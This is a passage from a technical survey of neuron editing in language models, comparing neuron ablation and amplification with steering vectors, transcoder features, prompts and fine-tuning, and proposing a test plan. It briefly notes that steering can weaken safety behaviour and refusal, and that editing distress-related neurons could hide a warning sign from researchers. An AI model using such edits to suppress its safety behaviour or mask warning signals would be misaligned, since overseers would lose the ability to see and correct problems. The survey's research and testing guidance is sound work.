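| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the abstract links that rise to a model with 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, and scores on seven other tests still fell to zero. One of these was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

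Qin and colleagues call these units neurons, but most of them belong to W_down. Those are apparently coordinates of the layer's output y, so zeroing one removes every neuron's contribution to it. The team also zeroed outputs of W_gate and W_up, which is the same as ablating the corresponding neuron, because a neuron's activation is zero if either its gate input or its up value is zero. Removing the ten highest-ranked units of this kind raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, but from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. Qin and colleagues describe the damage as mild, but it is mild only compared with a complete collapse, and a neuron edit that quadrupled perplexity would be useless in practice.

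Zeroing several units together can cause a collapse even when zeroing each one alone has almost no effect. Llama-3.2-3B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 13.5. Zeroing any one of them left perplexity between 13.4 and 13.7. Zeroing the most harmful set of three raised it to 30.2, and zeroing all four raised it to 386,563.

A model's critical units were the same across different kinds of text and across five languages, and they did not change after further training. A researcher could therefore find them once for each model and exclude them from all later edits.

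### How later layers can hide an effect

When a researcher ablates part of a model, later parts may make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this self-repair in attention layers, where one layer compensated for the loss of another, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, so it might be expected to encourage such compensation.

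*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Self-repair is the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score minus the fall in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

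Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the head's direct contribution changes by Δ, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × Δ

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, although no later component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed during the test, because zero ablation tends to change the stream's length more than other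 replacements do.

The rest comes from later components that respond to the missing signal. For example, an early head might add 1 point to a token's score, and a later neuron might subtract 0.7 in response. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, when the team ablated one head on the tokens where it mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Which neurons did this depended on the prompt.

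Ahmad and colleagues found a formula for the opposition to individual neurons in their true-or-false task. A later unit's contribution to the verdict roughly follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of the earlier signal, with 1 for the unedited model and 0 for no signal. Suppose a unit has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. It lowers the verdict by 1 in the unedited model and raises it by 0.5 once the signal is gone, so it makes the ablation look 1.5 smaller than it is. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

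Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not necessarily contradict the 30% estimate, because they replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite statement, and that replacement may not shorten the stream.

Self-repair can make an ablation test understate how much a neuron matters. Rushing and Nanda think this rarely hides the most important components, because these matter far more than the others. But an edit may look harmless only because other neurons compensate for it. If a later edit removes those neurons too, the two edits together could do much more damage than the sum of the damage measured for each separately.

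### Setting a capability budget in advance

A developer could set a limit on capability loss, then look for the strongest edit within that limit. Raj (2026) tested this approach in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using steering vectors rather than neurons, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down in each model, which gave 56 cases.

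In each case, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then tried strengths from −2 to 2. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the allowed loss on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Raj kept the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helped, and tested it unchanged on new questions. A setting passed if its effect on the behaviour was still significant and all three capability tests still met the same accuracy limit.

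| Permitted loss | Cases with a non-zero vector | Survived on new questions | Share of non-zero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural effects carried over to new questions almost unchanged. Of the 24 non-zero cases at the 1-point budget, 23 still had a significant effect on the behaviour, but only nine passed the capability tests.

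Some of the failures may not reflect real damage. Suppose that, on 1,500 questions, a vector turns 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right. The score is unchanged, but the standard error is √120 / 1,500, or 0.73 points, so the confidence interval extends 1.4 points below zero and the vector fails a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to such noise. Selection also favours strengths that barely passed by chance, which will often fail on new questions. Passing on the tuning questions is therefore weak evidence that a setting meets a tight budget.

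Other abilities declined even when the vectors stayed within the budget. With the 3-point vectors, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more when the vector was large relative to the residual stream. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases, but the average suggests a real decline that the three protected tests did not detect.

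Raj also collected 288 sets of three open-ended answers, with steering down, no steering and steering up. In 12 sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. These were a sixth of that model's sets. Raj left them out before a judge rated the rest, so the ratings exclude some of the worst failures. The vectors controlled open-ended answers less reliably than multiple-choice ones. Steering hallucination up and steering it down both raised the judge's hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

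### Side effects on other behaviours

Capability tests do not show whether an edit makes a model more verbose, less cautious or quicker to agree. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, another study of steering vectors, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such changes for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found vectors that reliably changed 52, 52 and 47 of the behaviours in the three models respectively. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

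For each pair of behaviours, a line was fitted to the score for one as the strength of steering towards the other increased. If steering towards thoroughness raises the score for giving examples from 2.0 to 2.6 over the usable range, the side effect is +0.6. The results form a matrix with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. Many of the effects followed one pattern, in which the vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the team removed it.

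The side effects of steering often depend on which of two traits is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The angle between two steering vectors, a common way to compare them, cannot predict these opposite effects because it is the same in both directions. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

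Ong and colleagues tried to forecast the effects without steering the model. From ordinary answers, they learned a matrix W that predicts how a change in one layer appears a few layers later, and a direction r_j that detects behaviour j there. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

(W v) · r_j

Suppose v = (1, 0), W turns it into (0.4, 0.6), and r_j = (−1, 1). The forecast is the dot product of W's output with r_j, −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, a slight increase in the behaviour. Taking the dot product of v itself with r_j would give −1, a forecast of a decrease.

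Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting size. Knowing which behaviours change easily, whatever the researcher steers, was a better way to find the largest side effects. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test, but they are too unreliable to replace testing. The scores also depend heavily on the judge model. A second model largely agreed with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 selected behaviours.

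### What carries over from vectors to neurons

Adding a constant to neuron j amounts to steering along w_j. The forecasting rule should therefore in principle work for this edit with w_j in place of v, though it still needs testing on neurons. The effects of ablation and damping are harder to forecast because they vary with the neuron's activation. A forecast based on the average activation would miss any damage confined to a few kinds of text.

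The survival rates and the number of side effects in the two studies do not carry over to neuron edits. Damping a neuron that is rarely active may have fewer side effects than adding a vector at every token, but damping a neuron with several unrelated uses could cause side effects that an averaged steering vector would avoid. The studies' procedure does work for any edit: setting the limit in advance, testing on new questions and measuring abilities not used in the tuning.

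Ong and colleagues note that steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Internal edits can do the same, so every edited model needs a new safety test.

### A minimum test plan

1. Choose the neurons, the strength of the edit and the largest acceptable loss on one set of questions. Run the final test on new questions, and do not adjust the edit afterwards.
2. Give the original and edited models the same questions and report how many answers changed in each direction. Claim "no loss" only if the whole 95% interval stays within the limit. For a limit of 1 point, plan for at least 5,000 questions.
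3. Measure perplexity on ordinary text, knowledge, and reasoning with written-out solutions. Keep at least one of these tests out of the tuning.
4. Let the model write complete answers and hold conversations of at least five turns in its normal chat format. Count repeated sentences, answers that never end and refusals of harmless requests, and keep the failures in the results.
5. Score at least ten other behaviours, including answer length and the behaviours most closely related to the target.
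6. Run the same tests on several sets of random neurons, matched on layer and typical activation.
7. Test all the selected neurons together, along with any earlier edits to the model. Repeat the test with a somewhat stronger edit or, for ablation, with more neurons from the ranking. If performance suddenly collapses, the planned edit is too close to the limit.
8. Repeat the original model's safety tests on the edited model.

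## Comparisons with steering vectors, learned features, prompts and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it, so a neuron edit that works may still be the wrong choice. Few experiments compare neuron edits with these alternatives directly, and much of the evidence comes from related methods, such as steering vectors.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

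Methods being compared should learn from the same examples, but the number of examples can still affect which one performs best. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On the larger model, steering vectors made from averages kept a relatively large part of their full effect with only a few examples, whereas LoRA needed many more. A test with few examples therefore favours these vectors over LoRA.

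A fair comparison also requires tuning each method to a similar degree. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a sparse-autoencoder feature had to be added to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this target at strengths between 2 and 10, and the other 12 did not reach it even at 20. A single strength for all of them would be too weak for some features, making them look useless, and too strong for others. The comparison of SPIN with fine-tuning had a related weakness, because SPIN was tuned more carefully than its competitors.

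Finally, a stronger effect means little if it comes with a greater loss of capability. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) steered models towards traits such as sycophancy and scored both the trait and the coherence of the text out of 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt scored 71.6 for the traits. An averaged steering vector scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, but only 34.8 at the prompt's higher level of coherence. A capability budget allows a fair comparison at one chosen level of loss, and plotting effect against loss for every strength allows one at all levels.

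### Many transcoder features match single neurons

A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer with features that each respond to one direction in the layer's input and add another direction to its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these directions with those of individual neurons. Neuron j's output direction is its column w_j. Its input direction is less obvious because a gated neuron reads its input through two rows of weights. If the gate input g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so with an up value of u the activation is roughly

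h ≈ g u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

A large g + u makes the activation strongly positive and a large g − u makes it strongly negative, so the team used the sum of the two rows as the input direction for positive activations and their difference for negative ones. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

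In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these features were rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma models, they made up 5.9% of features at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. Because they fire often, they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of feature activations at those two sizes.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. The team trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. With about 256,000 features in each transcoder, roughly 20,400 features reappeared in the other one, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features in each, only about 22,000 reappeared. The layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately.

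Transcoder features that match neurons can also affect a model's behaviour. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the features that match those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Steering with a neuron feature is therefore similar to adding a constant to the matching neuron, which needs no transcoder. But the match can be loose, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. The share of features with an input cosine above 0.5 also rose from 11% to 92% when the team started training with the features at neuron directions.

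Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the intended phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The paper doesn't compare neurons and features for steering, so its results can inform which units to look for but don't show which edit works better.

### Features built from groups of neurons

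Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, kept neurons as the basic unit but combined them. They recorded a layer's activations over many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, then approximated it as

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a feature, and its entries are how much each neuron contributes to that feature. Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so features can only be added together. The algorithm also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, which keeps the group of neurons in each feature small.

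A feature adds the weighted sum of its neurons' columns to the residual stream. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, a feature with weights of 2 on neuron 1 and −1 on neuron 3 adds 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1). Steering with this feature is the same as adding a different constant to each of its neurons.

The team tested 100 such features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. To equalise edit strength, they adjusted every method to the same seven levels of change in the model's output probabilities. At each level, the model continued the phrase "I think that" eight times with the feature added and eight times with it subtracted, which gave 112 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored the texts for the intended concept and for fluency.

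The neuron groups beat sparse-autoencoder features in every layer tested, and they often matched or beat averaged steering vectors built from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it. This is the most direct evidence that steering with neurons can work as well as steering with learned directions. But Shafran and colleagues reported each feature's best result over the 14 combinations of level and sign, without testing that choice on new text. They also did not test general capability or compare the groups with prompts.

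A smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large shows why a group may work better than one neuron. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Amplifying that set raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Thursday feature raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 points and changed the other days' scores by −1.7 to +0.6. Editing only the shared neurons could not have singled out one day.

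### Steering, prompts and fine-tuning on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers. They used 500 concepts per setting and supplied 144 examples of each, half of them with the concept. A judge scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is

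score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

or zero if any part is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An answer full of the concept but unrelated to the instruction scores 0. For each steering method and concept, the team tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

The table gives the results at layer 20. For the prompt baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. LoReFT is a form of ReFT, and ReFT-r1 trains a single steering direction. The last row comes from Heyman and Vandeputte's later experiment.

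| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the original comparison, prompts outperformed the other methods on both models, by a much wider margin on the larger one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) supports the result for prompts, reporting a score of 1.079 for a new set of prompts on Gemma-2-9B.

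AxBench also confirms that a good detector can be a poor way to change behaviour. Linear probes recognised the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but steering along their directions scored only 0.098. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features worked slightly worse when Wu and colleagues chose the features by AUROC than when they chose them by their existing labels.

Poor labels may have lowered the learned features' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength for each feature. Several sets of features then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though still below prompts. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompts also scored higher on them.

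A-PSR did beat prompts on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte had noticed that a prompt changes the model's activations strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas a constant steering vector pushes equally on every token. They therefore trained an add-on for each layer that changes the activation vector a to

a + α × ReLU(w · a + b) × z

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and α sets the overall strength. Training sets w, b and z so that the activations resemble those a prompt would produce. The added term has the same form as a simple feed-forward neuron, with input weights w and output vector z, so A-PSR in effect gives every layer one new neuron. But training determines what that neuron does, so this is no evidence that rescaling existing neurons would work as well.

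### Prompts had fewer side effects

Yang and colleagues included A-PSR in their comparison and measured side effects more broadly, including effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and wrongful refusals. They plotted the average of 11 such measures against the strength of the concept. No activation-steering method, on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without also causing more side effects.

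Some of the drawbacks are visible in the answers. The table shows changes on Gemma-2-2B with English instructions, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

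The averaged vector is clearly worse than a prompt on all three measures. A-PSR produces answers that express the concept more strongly than a prompt does but are less relevant, so either could be preferable. The average of 11 measures gives each one equal weight, but some steering methods did better than prompts on individual measures. A developer who cares mainly about one of those might reasonably prefer steering.

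Of the 23 methods, AUSteer is the closest to neuron editing because it edits selected individual units. The paper's table of results in other languages leaves out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in English. AUSteer is not in that table, so it had little effect on Gemma-2-2B in English.

However, these benchmarks only test whether a method can add a concept to an answer. Many neuron edits are meant to remove something, such as toxic language or a memorised phone number. Telling a model not to do something may work less well than telling it what to write about, so prompts may have less of an advantage on removal tasks.

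### Fixed and adaptive neuron edits

Pan and colleagues compared amplifying neurons by a fixed factor with amplifying them by a factor that depends on the question. Their pilot on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the neurons in every layer by average activation at the end of the prompt and amplified the 500 most active. They tested each layer separately on validation questions and kept the 21 of 36 layers where the edit helped.

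Amplifying neurons in those 21 layers raised accuracy on new questions from 31.56% to 32.92%. Amplifying neurons in all 36 layers lowered it to 29.41%. The test had about 2,400 questions, so the 1.36-point gain is roughly 33 more correct answers. If the edit switched 10% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.1 to 2.6 points. Results varied by subject, with a gain of 5.3 points in chemistry and a loss of 5.0 points (five questions) in philosophy. The edit uses different neurons for each subject, so a user would have to state the subject or run a separate classifier. The pilot had no random-neuron control either.

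In Q-NeuS, the full method, a trained controller gives each neuron a factor between 1 and 1.7, so it can amplify neurons but never damp them. During training, it tries four random selections of neurons on each question and learns from the ones that earn more than the group's average reward. The reward is

reward = correctness + margin − 0.1 × strength

The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus the highest log-probability of any wrong answer. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. The strength is the average squared distance of the factors from 1, which discourages large edits.

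Across seven Qwen and Ministral models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the controller raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 1.1 to 6.9 points. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-3B, the model used in the pilot. The controller did less well on unfamiliar tasks. On LiveBench, which includes coding and data analysis, accuracy fell in four of the seven models.

On Qwen3-8B, the team also trained LoRA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

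| Method on Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.20% | 33.84% | 28.43% | 92.65% |
| LoRA with GRPO | 48.33% | 33.84% | 30.77% | 93.18% |
| Q-NeuS | 48.53% | 36.87% | 29.54% | 93.25% |

Q-NeuS and LoRA both learned only from MMLU-Pro. Their scores on that test differ by about five questions, so they are effectively tied. Pan and colleagues conclude that Q-NeuS transfers better, and it scored higher on five of the seven other benchmarks. But its largest lead, on GPQA-Diamond, was six questions out of 198, and LoRA scored 1.2 points higher on the much larger SuperGPQA. Fixed amplification raised this model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by only 0.45 points.

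The controller learned from thousands of questions with known answers, while the researchers picked the fixed edit's factors by hand. The controller's better results therefore don't show that a neuron edit has to adapt to each question. Training one fixed factor per neuron on the same questions would show how much of the gain comes from adapting. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) gives some reason to expect that such factors would help. In models that process images and text, learned factors for individual neurons worked better than amplifying all the selected neurons equally.

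### Research use and deployment

These comparisons come from experiments on open-weight models, so they don't show that any developer has shipped a model with edited neurons. Research and deployment also have different requirements, because a researcher can accept some damage to the model if the edit helps explain how it works. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production, but value it as a causal test of whether a feature's label is right.

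Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons in Gemma 3 27B involved in signs of distress, which the model can show when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. Finding these neurons helps researchers study the behaviour, but the team acknowledges that editing them in a released model could hide a warning sign without fixing whatever causes it.

A deployed edit also has to work at one setting for every user. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steering methods at a fixed setting and checks control, capability and robustness together. Results that depend on choosing the best strength for each concept, as in AxBench, are likely to overstate how well a method would work in deployment.

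### Choosing a method

A prompt is the sensible first choice when a developer can describe the desired behaviour in words. It needs no access to the weights, and it did best in the broadest comparison of side effects. Its main drawbacks are that it adds computation to every request and gives weaker control, since a malicious user may get the model to ignore it. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens.

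Fine-tuning makes more sense than neuron editing when the model has to learn something new and the developer has plenty of good examples, because scaling existing neurons cannot supply missing knowledge. But fine-tuning can disturb other behaviours, as when privacy training lowered fairness scores, so it needs the same tests as a neuron edit.

A neuron edit is worth trying when the developer has the weights but few examples, and wants a permanent change that adds no tokens or run-time code. The target should be a narrow behaviour, such as a tendency to say "buy" by default in investment advice, and tests with matched random neurons should show that the selected neurons control that behaviour. The developer should also try a good prompt on the same questions. If the prompt works as well with fewer side effects, the edit is worthwhile only if the change has to be permanent or the extra tokens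 cost too much.

Developers can also combine methods. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on instructions about answer format, using both a prompt and a trained steering add-on in one layer. The models followed the instructions 7 to 24 percentage points more often than with the prompt alone, but their coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points. A fixed neuron edit could also be combined with a prompt, but whether this would bring a similar gain is untested.
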